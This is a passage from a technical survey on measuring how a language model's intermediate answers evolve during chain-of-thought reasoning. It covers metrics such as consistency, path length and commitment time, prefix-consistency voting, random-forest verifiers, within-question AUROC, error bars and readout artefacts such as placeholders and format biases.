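| 8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.23 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The column for 18, the final answer, is what Bachmann and colleagues call stability. The effective number of answers is exp(H), where H is the entropy of the row. It equals 1 when one answer has all the probability and 3 when three answers share it equally. Its average over the eleven readings is 2.2, so the probability was typically concentrated on about two answers.

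Path length measures how much probability moves during the trace. The movement between two neighbouring readings is their total variation distance,

Jₖ = ½ × Σ |pₖ₊₁(a) − pₖ(a)|,

with the sum running over all answers a. From step 6 to step 7, 12 loses 0.1, 18 loses 0.3 and 24 gains 0.4, so J is 0.4. Half the sum is the right measure because each unit of probability that leaves one answer also arrives at another. Adding the ten movements gives a path length of 1.8.

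Much of this movement cancels out, so the distance between the distributions at steps 0 and 10 is only 0.7. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues divide this distance by the path length to get directness, here 0.7/1.8 = 0.39. A directness of 1 would mean that no probability moved back and forth. They also compute (ΣJ)²/(KΣJ²), where K is the number of transitions, to measure how evenly the movement is spread over the trace. This value is 1 if every transition moves the same amount and 1/K if all the movement happens in one transition. In the example, it is 0.74.

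Their commitment time is the step from which one answer's probability stays at or above a chosen threshold until the end, divided by the length of the trace. With a threshold of 0.8, the example commits to 18 at step 9, for a commitment time of 0.9. With a threshold of 0.6, it commits at step 8, for a time of 0.8. They leave traces that never commit out of the average commitment time, and traces with no movement, which have no directness score, out of the average directness. A mean commitment time should therefore appear with the share of traces that committed.

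They also count returns, which are readings where an answer regains the lead after losing it. The example has three, which happen to be the same events as its transient flips. Unlike a flip, a return can come after any delay. Their method tracks the set of leading answers, so an exact tie complicates the counts of both switches and returns. If the lead passes from 12 to a tie between 12 and 18 and then to 18, they count two switches.

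Sampling noise can produce a long path by itself. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues draw 16 continuations per prefix. If two answers each have a true probability of 0.5 throughout a trace, the probabilities estimated from two independent sets of 16 continuations will still differ by 0.14 on average. Ten transitions would then give an apparent path length of about 1.4, when the true length is zero. The researchers divide path length by the number of transitions to compare traces of different lengths, but this doesn't remove the noise. Drawing more samples per prefix would reduce it.

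### Why an entropy curve cannot identify the leading answer

Entropy doesn't show which answer is ahead. In the table above, steps 2, 4 and 7 all have an effective number of 2.57, but their leading answers are 18, 12 and 24.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable by comparing two traces. The probabilities of answers a and b stay at 0.9 and 0.1 in the first trace, and at 0.1 and 0.9 in the second. Swapping the probabilities only reorders the terms of the entropy sum, so both traces have an entropy of 0.33 at every step, and no procedure can recover the answer probabilities from the entropy curve. The same proof works for any larger number of answers if the additional ones have zero probability.

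These two traces end on different answers, so someone who knew the final answer could still tell them apart. If the probability of a instead went from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0.9 in one trace and from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9 in the other, both would end on a with entropies of 0.33, 0.69 and 0.33. Someone who knew only the entropy curve and the final answer couldn't tell which trace started on a and which started on b.

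### Rechecking inflates stability

Consistency rises if a model keeps writing after it has found its answer. For example, a ten-step trace that stays on a wrong value through A7 and reaches its final answer at step 8 has a consistency of 0.2, because only A8 and A9 match the final answer. If the model then adds 30 steps of rechecking without changing the answer, 32 of 40 states match and the consistency is 0.8. The volatility falls from 0.7 to 0.18 and the convergence ratio from 0.8 to 0.2, while the convergence point stays at step 8.

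Such rechecking is common. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) split traces from four reasoning models into steps and used GPT-5 to label the steps in which a model commented on its own reasoning. These often made up about a third of all steps or more. For Qwen3-8B, 40–58% of these steps rechecked an earlier result, and roughly 85–95% of the rechecks only confirmed it. For all four models, the share of steps commenting on the reasoning was largest on MATH-500, which is easier than the AIME contests in the comparison. Length-based scores may therefore make traces on easy problems look more stable partly because those traces contain more checking.

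The same effect can penalise a model for being concise. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) includes a problem on which the original model made seven unnecessary checks of its answer, one trained version made three, and another made none. If each model first had the answer at step 8 and each check took one step, the consistency scores would be 7/15 = 0.47 for the original model, 3/11 = 0.27 for the version with three checks, and 0 for the version with none. Repeating a conclusion is enough to raise the score, which also undermines Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that high consistency may indicate more deliberative reasoning.

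Zhou and colleagues argue that consistency is unrelated to length, citing a correlation of −0.0185. Correlating the average lengths and consistencies of their four models gives exactly this number, so it seems to be computed from four data points. A correlation across model averages also can't show how consistency changes as one trace gets longer.

*APR* recommends defining redundancy by the stability of the answer rather than by the first appearance of the correct one, since models also add redundant checks after wrong answers. Text added at the end of a trace can change a ratio but doesn't move the convergence point, so the simplest remedy is to report that point, in steps or tokens, beside any ratio.

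### Late readings can simply copy the answer

Once a trace contains the sentence "The answer is 18", a forced answer of 18 may require only copying. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid this by counting commitment only before the answer appears in the text. They test yes-or-no tasks, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and require the model to end with a verdict on a separate line. A parser finds the first token at which the verdict is readable. At every earlier token, they compute

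δ = log P(yes) − log P(no).

The model has committed once the leading answer matches the eventual verdict, |δ| is at least 2, and the leading answer stays the same until the verdict appears. A δ of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88 for "yes" when the two answers are the only options. The lead is the number of tokens between commitment and the readable verdict. In the main parity task, the lead averaged about 17 tokens, and the verdict was readable at about token 43.

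A similar cutoff also fixes the padding problem. If the trace that found its answer at step 8 wrote it down in that same step, only A0 to A7 would count, and its consistency would be 0 with or without the 30 steps of rechecking.

The cutoff is harder to place in ordinary reasoning. If the model in the main trajectory had written 18 as a guess at step 2, cutting there would discard every later revision. A researcher could cut at the first explicit statement of the final answer that the model doesn't later withdraw, but has to apply the same rule to every trace.

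Continuation sampling can produce another kind of automatic agreement. If the model wrote the trace by greedy decoding, continuing greedily from any of its prefixes reproduces the rest of the trace. Every reading then matches the final answer, so consistency is 1 and volatility is 0 whatever the reasoning contains. Zhang, Chen and colleagues avoid this by scoring the probabilities of both answers at each point. Sampling continuations at a nonzero temperature also avoids it.

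### Agreement by chance

If a question has k options and each reading were an independent random choice, about 1/k of the readings would match the final answer. A consistency of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance on a yes-or-no question, but well above chance with five options. A standard correction is

corrected consistency = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀),

where c is the measured consistency and c₀ the level expected by chance. With five options, c₀ is 0.2 and a consistency of 0.5 becomes 0.375. With two options it becomes 0. CoVo has an extreme version of the problem when every sampled trace gives the same answer, because the candidate set then has one member and every state matches it. Zhang and colleagues leave such questions out.

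In practice, 1/k is too low a baseline. Zhou and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write random thoughts, then combined them into chains of 2 to 32 thoughts for ten AQuA questions with five options each. The chains' average consistency ranged from 0.66 to 0.92, whereas 1/k is 0.2. The question alone probably made one option the most likely answer, and irrelevant text rarely changed which option that was.

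The same model's real traces on AQuA had an average consistency of 0.48. Even with the lowest value for random thoughts as c₀, the corrected score is −0.53. The comparison is loose because the random chains covered only ten questions, but it suggests that useful reasoning can lower consistency by changing the model's answer. A researcher can measure a better baseline by replacing the steps of each trace with irrelevant text of the same length and reading the answers again.

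### Which scores to report together

Separating the cases above takes a few scores together. In the table, "one change" is the trace that gives 12 five times and then 18, and "late answer" is the one that stays on a wrong value until step 8. The last row counts only readings taken before the text of the step where the model first writes its final answer, which is assumed to be step 9 in the first two traces and step 8 in the others.

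| | Main trajectory | One change | Late answer | Late answer with 30 rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Consistency | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Convergence point | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Switches | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Consistency before the answer appears | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |

A report on forced answers should include all five rows, the token count at convergence and the chance baseline, as well as k if any values are smoothed. When a researcher has whole distributions, the most useful additions are path length, reported with the number of samples per prefix, and commitment time, reported with its threshold and the share of traces that ever commit.

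## How to compare several sampled traces of one question

When a question has no answer options, sampling it several times produces a list of candidate answers to score. It also shows whether traces that end on different answers differ in their earlier steps.

### The distance matrix

Zhang and colleagues sample N traces for a question and collect the K distinct final answers. For each trace, they fill in a matrix with one row per intermediate state and one column per answer:

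D[i, k] = d(sᵢ, yₖ).

Each entry is the CoVo distance described earlier, the mean negative log-probability per token. The first column holds the distances to the trace's own answer. A state is consistent if the smallest number in its row is in that column.

Suppose four traces, A to D, end with the answers 18, 18, 12 and 24. Then N is 4 and K is 3. The table shows an invented matrix for trace A, where s₀ is the question alone.

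| State | Distance to 18 | Distance to 12 | Distance to 24 | Nearest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 12 |
| s₁ | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 18 |
| s₂ | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 24 |
| s₃ | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 18 |
| s₄ | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 18 |

Three of the five states are nearest to 18, so the consistency is 0.6. The last mismatch is at s₂, so the volatility is 0.4. Repeating this for the other three traces might give:

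| Trace | Final answer | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | Consistency | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 18 | 18 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 18 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 12 | 12 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| D | 24 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 12 | 24 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Trace C has the highest consistency only because s₀ is counted. All four traces start from the same question, so they have the same nearest answer at s₀. Here that answer is 12, which gives trace C a match before it contains any reasoning. Without s₀, traces A, B and C all have a consistency of 0.75. Counting s₀ only favours traces that end in the answer nearest at the start, so it is better to leave it out when comparing traces of one question.

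### How the candidate set changes the score

Adding a candidate can lower a trace's consistency but can't raise it. If the new column's distance in a row is smaller than the distance to the trace's own answer, a match becomes a mismatch. Any existing mismatch remains, because the rival that was already nearer is still in the row. For the same reason, volatility can't fall.

Trace A shows how much the scores can change while the text stays the same. If the researcher had sampled only traces A, B and C, 24 would not be a candidate answer. State s₂ would then be nearest to 18, so trace A would have a consistency of 0.8 and a volatility of 0. With only traces A and B, 18 would be the only candidate and the consistency would be 1.

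Consistency scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of samples. Even then, a hard question tends to produce more distinct answers than an easy one, which lowers the consistency of all its traces. Different forms of the same answer, such as 3/2 and 1.5, also lower consistency, so the researcher should merge them before building the matrix.

When all the traces agree, K is 1 and every consistency score is trivially 1. Zhang and colleagues leave these questions out, which biases the sample. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 95% of the time and the researcher draws eight traces. All eight are correct with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the question stays in the sample only about a third of the time. When it does stay, at least one trace is wrong, and on average only 85% are correct. A question that the model answers correctly half the time, and otherwise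 always answers with the same wrong answer, stays in more than 99% of the time.

The remaining questions are therefore harder than the original set. The filter also removes questions on which every trace gives the same wrong answer, where agreement is most misleading. A study that uses the filter should report how many questions it removed and how many of those the model answered correctly.

### Continuing from points inside one trace

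Another way to get several answers is to have the model continue one trace from different points. Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, generate a trace by greedy decoding and split it into "subthoughts" at words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". The model continues from the end of each subthought to a final answer, so a trace with n subthoughts yields n answers. The method then returns the most common of these instead of the original trace's answer.

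They also compute the base-2 entropy of the n answers. If five of eight continuations end on 18, two on 12 and one on 24, the most common answer is 18 and the entropy is 1.30 bits.

Hammoud and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. They generated the continuations with greedy decoding and at temperature 1.0. Taking the most common answer raised accuracy by up to 13.33 percentage points on AIME 2024 and up to 10 points on AIME 2025, but lowered it by 6.66 points for one model and 3.33 points for another.

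Each AIME set has 30 questions, so the largest gain is four questions. If the method gained four and lost none, a sign test would give a two-sided p-value of 0.125, which is weak evidence even before allowing for the 28 combinations of model, year and decoding method. The better evidence for the method is that gains were common across models. A reported drop of 6.66 points means that the most common answer turned at least two correct results into wrong ones, which contradicts Hammoud and colleagues' statement that they never saw this happen.

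The token limit also complicates the comparison. Each call to the model could generate up to 8,192 new tokens, so a trace continued from a late point could use more tokens in total than the original trace was allowed. Some of the gain may come from these extra tokens, especially where the original trace ran out. Adjusting for prefix length, as Bachmann and colleagues did, would have avoided this.

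Average entropy was lower on the questions that the original trace answered correctly. However, this compares different questions, and an easy question tends to produce both a correct answer and agreement among continuations, so the entropy could be measuring difficulty. The maximum entropy also depends on the number of continuations, which varies between traces. It is 2 bits for four answers and 6 bits for 64, so a trace that contains many words like "Wait" can reach a higher entropy.

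### Prefix consistency

A researcher can compare traces of the same question directly by sampling many of them and testing each one separately. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each trace after 75% of its tokens, have the model generate the rest again, and check whether it reaches the original answer. This applies the stability measure from continuation sampling to many traces, with one prefix and one continuation per trace.

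Each original trace and its continuation form a group with two answers. If the answers match, that answer scores 1. If they differ, each scores 1/2. The method raises these scores to a power and adds them up for each answer across all groups. With the third power, an answer gets 1 vote from a group where both answers match and 1/8 from a group where they differ. Answers that first appear in a continuation also get votes, so they can win.

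The method is useful only if correct answers are reproduced more often than wrong ones. Iwase and colleagues call the reproduction rate r_C for correct answers and r_W for wrong ones. They measured both rates for five models on FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of difficult science problems, and on three mathematics contests, AIME 2025, HMMT February 2026 and Brumo 2025. r_C was higher than r_W in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows four of them, including those with the smallest and largest differences.

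| Model and benchmark | r_C | r_W | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% | 0.719 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% | 0.669 |
| Nemotron3-30B, Brumo 2025 | 75.6% | 15.3% | 0.801 |
| Nemotron2-9B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 45.0% | 37.5% | 0.537 |

The AUROC follows directly from the two rates. A correct trace outranks a wrong one if the correct answer returns and the wrong one doesn't, which has probability r_C(1 − r_W). If both return or neither does, the scores tie, and a tie counts as half. Adding these terms gives

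AUROC = (1 + r_C − r_W) / 2.

For the first row, this is (1 + 0.660 − 0.223)/2 = 0.719, while the best alternative in that setting reached 0.570. Prefix consistency had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20 settings. The alternatives included the model's confidence in the tokens it wrote and its own estimate of the probability that its answer was true. The models had originally judged whether two answers were equivalent. When Iwase and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade 12 settings, prefix consistency beat the best alternative in the same nine as before.

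A returning answer is still only moderate evidence that the answer is correct. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 61.7% of its wrong answers. One reason may be that a trace often states its answer before the 75% mark, so the continuation can copy it. Consistent with this explanation, when Iwase and colleagues cut GPT-OSS-20B's AIME traces at 25% instead, r_C fell from 87.8% to 73.0% and r_W from 42.6% to 17.1%, which widened the difference between them from 45 to 56 points. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, however, the same change narrowed the difference slightly, from 41.4 to 39.1 points. An earlier cut also takes more compute, because the model has to rewrite more of each trace.

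At the 75% cut, an original trace and its continuation should together take about 1.25 times as many tokens as one trace. Even so, weighting votes by prefix consistency reached the accuracy plateau of majority voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens across the 20 settings. The largest reduction was 21-fold, with GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad.

These savings depend heavily on the target accuracy, which Iwase and colleagues set at 99% of the way from the accuracy of a single sample to the plateau. In the setting with the 21-fold saving, majority voting needed 107,000 tokens per problem to get 90% of the way and 2.5 million to get 99% of the way. At a target of 75%, prefix consistency needed about two thirds as many tokens as majority voting. Where a single sample was already nearly as accurate as the plateau, prefix consistency could use more tokens than majority voting, as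 with Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, where it needed 1.44 times as many.

The gain seems to come from the weighting rather than from better second attempts. The regenerated answers were about as accurate as the original ones, and an ideal selector, which picks a correct answer whenever one is available, did about equally well with either method's pool of answers.

The same tests compare the subthought method more fairly, because they give each method an equal token budget. With one million tokens per problem, GPT-OSS-20B scored 77.8% on HMMT with subthought completion and 77.5% with majority voting. Majority voting scored higher on FrontierScience-Olympiad (52.3% to 51.8%) and AIME 2025 (89.6% to 88.6%). The improvements that Hammoud and colleagues found over a single trace therefore don't show that the method is better than spending the same tokens on independent samples.

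### When a minority answer can win

Iwase and colleagues prove that prefix consistency can recover a correct answer that loses a majority vote. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, one correct and one wrong, and let π be the probability that a sample is correct. There are three kinds of group:

- With probability π × r_C, the original answer is correct and returns. The correct answer gets the full vote.
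- With probability (1 − π) × r_W, the original answer is wrong and returns. The wrong answer gets the full vote.
- Otherwise, the group contains one correct and one wrong answer. Both get the same reduced vote, so the group doesn't affect which is ahead.

With enough samples, the correct answer therefore wins if

π × r_C > (1 − π) × r_W,

which rearranges to

π > r_W / (r_C + r_W).

The reduced vote cancels out, so the threshold is the same whichever power of the score the method uses. With the rates for GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, the threshold is 0.223/(0.660 + 0.223), or about 25%, compared with more than 50% for plain voting.

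For example, suppose 30 of 100 samples are correct and the other 70 share the same wrong answer. Plain voting chooses the wrong answer by 70 votes to 30. Regeneration reproduces about 20 of the correct answers (30 × 0.660) and about 16 of the wrong ones (70 × 0.223), so the correct answer should win.

That margin is small compared with random variation. Under a normal approximation, the correct answer would win only about 76% of the time with 100 samples, and raising this to 98% would take about 800. The theorem describes what happens as the number of samples grows without limit, so a question just above the threshold can still get the wrong answer at a practical sample size.

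The 25% figure is also too low for hard questions. It is based on reproduction rates averaged over many problems, but the theorem applies to the rates for a single problem. Iwase and colleagues found that r_C falls as problems get harder for a model, while r_W changes much less. If r_C were 40% on a hard problem and r_W stayed at 22.3%, the threshold would be 36%.

Most open-ended questions have more than two possible answers, which also changes the comparison with plain voting. A correct answer with 30% of the samples wins a plain vote if the other 70% are split equally among seven wrong answers. For this general case, Iwase and colleagues give two conditions that together guarantee success with enough samples, for any of the three powers they tested. The correct answer must return in more groups than any single wrong answer, and be the most common answer when the original and regenerated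 answers are counted together.

They checked these conditions on the problems for which GPT-OSS-120B gave at least one correct and one wrong answer. FrontierScience-Olympiad had 73 such problems. The first condition held on 64.4% of them, and where it held, the second also held 93.6% of the time, so the theorem covers about 60% of these problems. The first condition failed on about a third of them, where a wrong answer was at least as reproducible overall as the correct one.

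### Training a verifier on the trajectories

Prefix consistency uses a fixed rule to turn stability into votes, whereas Zhou and colleagues train a verifier to do this. The verifier is a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees. For each state in a trace, it receives the normalised distance to each answer option and whether the state matches the final answer. It then predicts whether the trace is correct, and this prediction weights the trace's vote.

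The forest was trained on 20 questions from each dataset, with ten traces per question. Its inputs all come from the language model's own probabilities, but training also requires an answer key to label which traces were correct.

Zhou and colleagues tested four Llama models on AQuA, using four prompting or search methods with each model and ten traces per question. The verifier improved on unweighted voting by only about two percentage points on average, with a range of zero to five. Each test set had 50 questions, so two points equal one question.

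The gains on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, were much larger. With 50 traces per question, Llama-3.2-3B reached 66% accuracy with the verifier, while unweighted voting levelled off at about 30%. But 30% is well below the 50% expected from guessing. If every trace gave a yes or a no, reversing each majority decision would raise accuracy to about 70%, higher than with the verifier. The low baseline could also come from a problem in extracting the answers. This result therefore doesn't show how much the verifier would improve a voting system that works normally.

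The order of the distances also needs checking. To plot several questions together, Zhou and colleagues put the distance to the correct answer first, and they evaluated the verifier on the questions from the plots. If the forest received the distances in that order, it could learn that the first position marks the correct option. A forest that fully used this clue would identify correct traces almost perfectly, so the small gains on other datasets suggest that this one didn't. A replication should shuffle the options before computing the input.

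Zhou and colleagues tested each verifier on the three datasets it wasn't trained on. Accuracy rose in four of the 12 combinations and stayed the same in the other eight. A verifier trained on AQuA raised accuracy on StrategyQA by 4.5 points, but one trained on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, didn't change it. No verifier raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, not even the one trained on it.

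Verifiers transferred unevenly between models. Those trained on traces from the 70-billion-parameter model raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.5 points, while a verifier trained on the smaller model's own traces raised it by 2.5. None of these verifiers improved the 8-billion-parameter model. Researchers should therefore test a verifier on labelled questions from the intended task, with traces from the intended model, before relying on it.

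### Comparing traces within a question

A stability score that only separates easy questions from hard ones can seem to separate correct traces from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, getting nine answers right on the easy question and one right on the hard question. Every trace has a consistency of 0.9 on the easy question and 0.3 on the hard one.

Within each question, the correct and wrong traces have the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. But if the researcher pools all 20 traces, a randomly chosen correct trace has a 90% chance of coming from the easy question, and a randomly chosen wrong trace has a 90% chance of coming from the hard one. The correct trace then has the higher score 81% of the time, and the scores tie 18% of the time. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

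Iwase and colleagues avoid this by computing the AUROC separately for each question and then averaging. This is the right measure for voting because voting only compares traces of the same question. They cite a 2025 study by Taubenfeld and colleagues that makes the same argument. In that study, the confidence measure whose values best matched actual accuracy improved voting the least, so even a well-calibrated measure needs a within-question test.

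Comparing traces of the same question also solves a problem with the distance matrix. These traces all share the same candidate set, so the number of candidates can't explain differences in their consistency.

A pooled AUROC is still useful for deciding which answers a person should check, since a score that detects hard questions can help with that even if it can't rank the traces of one question. A study can report both values, as long as it doesn't present the pooled one as evidence that stable reasoning is more often correct than unstable reasoning on the same problem.

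### How many samples and what error bars

Comparing traces within a question requires at least one correct and one wrong trace. Iwase and colleagues drew 128 traces per problem for four of their models and 64 for the fifth. If a model is right 20% of the time on a problem, 128 traces include about 26 correct ones, and an r_C of 66% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. With 16 traces, only about three would be correct, and the standard error would be about 26 points. Even 128 traces give only a rough value for a single problem, so averages over many problems are more informative.

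The number of questions matters at least as much. If the within-question AUROC varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, then the average over 64 questions is accurate to about ±0.05 (two standard errors). In one of the 20 settings, only 17 questions had both correct and wrong answers. With the same spread, the margin would be about ±0.10, which is larger than many of the differences between competing scores.

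Traces from the same question also resemble each other, so treating them as independent makes the error bars too narrow. With m traces per question and a correlation of ρ between traces of the same question, the true standard error is larger by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 128 traces per question and a correlation of only 0.05 between them, the standard error is 2.7 times what it would be if the traces were independent. Iwase and colleagues found that ignoring this dependence would have made their standard errors for reproduction rates two to four times too small.

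The researcher can estimate a 95% interval for the score by resampling questions instead of traces. They draw questions at random with replacement until the new set is as large as the original, keep all the traces of each chosen question, and recompute the score. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. To compare two scores, the researcher should compute both on the same resampled questions each time and take the interval of their difference.

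The error bars that Iwase and colleagues report for voting accuracy show how much it varies when the method draws repeatedly from a fixed pool of traces. They don't include the uncertainty from having few questions. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025 with a budget of five million tokens, majority voting scored 90.0%, and the version of prefix consistency that squares the score reached 93.0%, with an error bar of ±0.2 points. On 30 questions, that 3-point difference amounts to about one question.

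## How to check that the probe is not creating the answers

Forced answering can't return "no answer yet", because the model fills the answer box whatever the prefix contains. An early reading may therefore be a placeholder that the model would never have written on its own, and the same placeholder can appear in many readings. Mo and colleagues forced an answer every 64 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using a short added query that they call a probe (unrelated to the activation probes described earlier). In one MATH-500 problem, the correct answer is a cosine of −24/25. The first 27 readings were all 0. Of the next 23, one was −24/25 and the rest were option letters, although the problem isn't multiple choice. Only the last seven readings were consistently −24/25.

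Taken at face value, the 57 readings in this trajectory give six switches and a consistency of 0.14. Mo and colleagues instead regard the 0 as a placeholder the model gave before doing any real work. If the correct answer had been 0, the same placeholder would have raised the consistency, so placeholders can make the measured consistency too low or too high.

### Asking with two wordings

If a model has settled on an answer, it should give that answer however the query is worded. Mo and colleagues tested this on 652 completed traces from two models, covering MATH-500 and two school mathematics contests. At each of 46,360 positions, they forced an answer twice, once with their own query and once with the query from CertaIndex, a published early-stopping method. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% in the final third.

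Neither query was simply worse, since their shares of correct answers differed by only 0.9 percentage points. A model that had settled early on a wrong value would have given that value both times. The experiment is therefore good evidence that many early readings depend on the query, but 54% isn't the share of placeholders. A model undecided between 12 and 13 could answer 12 to one query and 13 to the other without either being a placeholder, and both queries could produce the same placeholder 0.

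*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* concludes that the forcing text matters little, which seems to contradict this result. In traces that also gave an answer when cut off without that text, the answers with and without it were both right or both wrong 85.7% of the time. But two different wrong answers count as agreement by this measure and as a mismatch in an answer trajectory, so the wording can change the consistency score while leaving accuracy almost unchanged.

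### What the wrong agreements were

In a separate exploratory test, Mo and colleagues collected 134 cases in which successive readings agreed on a wrong answer. Two annotators independently labelled all of them.

| What the repeated answer was | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An intermediate quantity, placeholder or guess, before the model had converged | 76 | 56.7% |
| A format artefact, such as an option letter for a question without options | 25 | 18.7% |
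| A wrong answer on which the model had settled | 33 | 24.6% |

One of the paper's examples of a format artefact is the question "What fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches?" Every reading from token 384 to token 1,600 was the letter D, and the correct 1/8 appeared only at the last reading.

These shares come from one model on one benchmark, with one random seed and a limit of 3,072 tokens, so they shouldn't be applied to other models. Even for this setting, the 56.7% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points because it is based on 134 cases. Mo and colleagues also required only a short run of agreement, and they acknowledge that unconverged answers are most common in short runs. The sample does show that a repeated answer isn't necessarily a belief, but it contains no correct agreements, so it can't show how often a correct early reading was a placeholder that happened to be right.

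### Text that pulls the forced answer

A model forced to answer can also copy a nearby number. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* tested this at 90 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had the correct answer. The researchers inserted a false correction that was worded as the model's own second thoughts and gave a wrong answer. The model repeated that answer 64.4% of the time when forced to answer immediately. When allowed to continue, it ended on the correct answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion.

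*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) similarly reports that models given a completed chain tend to take the answer from the text instead of working through the steps again. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) found much less copying. Sentences that declared an answer didn't explain most of the benefit of the reasoning text, and the model followed a swapped-in cue to a wrong answer only 6–8% of the time. Copying seems to depend heavily on the model and on how the answer appears in the text, so researchers should measure it in their own setup.

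Unfinished arithmetic can have the same effect without any false hint. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model solved 98–99% of a set of addition problems with no written reasoning. When forced to answer two thirds of the way through a written calculation, they were correct only 17–22% of the time, but accuracy recovered to 89–96% once the reasoning was complete. The paper suggests that partial results in the text pull the answer towards intermediate quantities, even if the model still has the information it needs. Such a dip lowers measured consistency, but it doesn't show that the model had settled on a different answer.

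### Answers that resume the calculation

Sometimes the model keeps reasoning when it is queried. In the lemon-tree trace, a model stopped after step 5 might write "90 / 7.50 = 12, so 12 years". The reading at step 5 would then be 12, although the trace doesn't contain that division until step 7, so convergence would look earlier than it was.

*OS-Pruner* (2026), which tests a method for shortening reasoning, let models answer freely instead of opening an answer box for them. When reasoning was cut very early, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B compensated by reasoning in the answer section, whereas GPT-OSS-20B gave only a final answer. Comparing the two models' convergence points would therefore be unfair unless the readout prevented further reasoning. Opening an answer box makes further reasoning less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a model can write a sum inside the box, as Gemma 4 often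 did.

The addition study allowed 16 tokens for each intermediate answer and excluded responses that didn't answer immediately. Excluding them can make the reasoning look more settled than it was, because a model is probably more likely to resume calculating when it doesn't have the answer yet. Counting these responses as mismatches avoids this bias, and a study that excludes them should at least report how many there were.

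### Shared first tokens and parsing errors

The first-token collisions described earlier, such as 49 with 420, led Scalena and colleagues to discard 8–9% of the traces for each model overall.

Since the filter discards a trace for a single collision, it probably removes a larger share of long traces than of short ones. If each reading had an independent 1% chance of a collision, 82% of traces with 20 readings would remain, but only 13% of those with 200.

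Errors in the comparison software are harder to notice. Mo and colleagues found that an incomplete installation of their grader would treat 0.5 and 1/2 as different and report low accuracy without a warning, so they prevented the program from running in that state. Parsing failures can also create false agreement. If a parser returns an empty string whenever it finds no answer, and the program compares those strings, ten failures in a row look like a stable answer. Rejecting empty strings and single letters fixes some of these cases, but it doesn't catch a placeholder such as 0, and it would remove valid multiple-choice answers.

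### Biases that look like stability

If something other than the reasoning makes a readout favour one candidate, the readout may favour it at every prefix and produce a very stable trajectory. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example in which Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, had to say what type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. The researchers rotated the options through four orders, and the model answered A every time, so it was correct only when A was heat.

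Written reasoning doesn't necessarily remove this bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) compared four models with and without a chain of thought. When the models reasoned first, the estimated preference for a position grew in three and reversed direction in the fourth.

Candidate scoring has the length biases described earlier. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) recommends dividing the log-probability by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens, which it says removes the bias. *Under the Influence* (2026) argues that normalising for length replaces length bias with a bias that depends on how words split into tokens. The two claims may be compatible, since a character count doesn't depend on the tokens. A researcher can score the candidates per token and per character and check whether the same candidate scores highest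 both ways.

Some candidates are also likely whatever the question is. Pointwise mutual information corrects for this:

score(c) = log p(c | s) − log p(c),

where the second term is the log-probability of candidate c without the question or the reasoning. If a candidate leads at every prefix before this correction but not after it, the original stability reflected how common the answer is.

### Sampling noise

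If a researcher samples the forced answers, the trajectory can change when the model's preferences don't. Suppose the model gives 12 a probability of 0.8 and 13 a probability of 0.2 at every prefix. Two independent readings then differ with probability

1 − Σp² = 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32.

Over ten transitions, this produces about three switches on average. Greedy decoding would produce none, but its answer can change completely after a very small shift in probability, such as when 12 falls from 51% to 49% and 13 takes the lead.

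The spacing of the readings also affects how many switches are found, so switch counts are comparable only at the same spacing. In a matched set of 240 traces, *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* took readings every 1,024 or 512 tokens and found five traces with an early correct answer and a wrong final one. With readings every 256 tokens, it found seven.

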